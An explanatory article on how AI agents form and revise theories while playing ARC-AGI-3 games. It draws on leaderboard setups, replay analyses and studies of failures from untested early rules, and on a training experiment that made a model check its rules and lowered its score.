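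Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched in March 2026. In November, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard setup carries forward notes the model has selected, while the adapted one preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. A model that keeps only selected notes could lose evidence against its current theory, but the scores alone can't show whether this happened. Scores also depend on how few actions an agent uses, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent got stuck.

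The best model can therefore avoid or escape wrong theories well enough to master these games. But an unfinished level is a clear sign that something is wrong, and an agent that has found a mediocre way to do a job may get no such sign.

Earlier models did get stuck on wrong theories. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) used coding agents to compare 160 replays with written solutions, and people checked the findings. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model developed its mistake into a rule that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

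On the first level, this theory resembled a decoy, because acting on it succeeded as expected. On the second level, acting on it failed. The agent therefore had evidence against the theory but didn't use it well, whereas an agent in a bad bootstrap never gets such evidence.

Better harnesses make agents test their theories more deliberately. In a log from *OPINE-World* (2026), a system that writes and revises a program for each game, the agent planned to fill three cups in the hope of finishing the level. When all three were full, the reward was zero, so the agent ruled out full cups as the goal. *Schema* (2026), whose agents also write programs, reports that a certification step helped Claude Opus 4.8 check whether its hypotheses were correct.

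*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier et al., 2026) examined 119 games won by agents with such harnesses. The agents accepted 593 wrong conclusions about how the games worked and later corrected 451 of them. The other 142 evidently didn't prevent a win. The count excludes failed games, so it doesn't measure how often a wrong conclusion prevents a win.

About 12% of these agents' actions served only to gather information, and another 31% served both to gather information and to pursue a goal. But the agents usually sought information with a specific hypothesis in mind. Only 11% of their information-seeking actions explored something unfamiliar without one, compared with 41% for people playing the same games. Exploring without a hypothesis can reveal a possibility that is missing from all of an agent's hypotheses, much as random actions can when every model in an ensemble is wrong.

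### Did the early theory cause the failure?

In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) came closest to answering this question, using a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They selected 109 games in which the model had stopped on a level, nearly always one it had completed in another attempt. AI reviewers with access to the games' source code assigned each failure a main category. The most common was a wrong theory of the level, with 38 cases.

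In a closer reading of 50 of these games, the model always stated a rule. The reviewers judged that in 11 games it tested the rule properly before relying on it, in 25 it did so partly, and in 14 not at all. These figures are uncertain, because a second, blind reading of 32 of the games found a test in 21 of them, compared with only eight in the first reading.

One failure looks like a bad bootstrap. The model pressed a key once, concluded that only one piece on the board could move, and never clicked on another. In all six successful attempts at that level, it clicked on another piece within nine actions. But in 32 of the 50 games, the model kept its theory even though its prompt already contained results that contradicted it.

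Aioanei and colleagues also restarted failed games from a chosen point, with the same board and the same conversation. From four such points, the model completed the level in 19 of 40 new attempts without help, usually with a smaller budget than it had already used. Unlike the delivery robot, a language model samples its replies, so it can respond differently to the same record. But the researchers didn't look for points where the model held a wrong theory, so the result doesn't show how easily it abandons one.

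None of these analyses isolates an early wrong theory as the cause of a later failure. A direct test would restart the same game many times, remove or replace only the theory in the conversation, and compare how often the model succeeds.

Aioanei and colleagues did make a similar comparison with missing facts. In one game, a bar turned orange and then grey again between the two images the model saw. The stored record included the change, but the model overlooked it. A short note about the colour raised completed attempts from 9 of 20 to 17 of 20. In three other games, 14 of 30 attempts succeeded with or without a similar note.

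They then trained the model to check its rules. Among replies that defined a rule, the share that compared it with the game record rose from 18% to 82%. But on 30 new games with the same time limits, the model completed 55 levels, down from 141. The typical reply also became more than three times as long, so the checks themselves may not have caused the whole decline. Every training example included a check, so the model had no examples of when to skip one.
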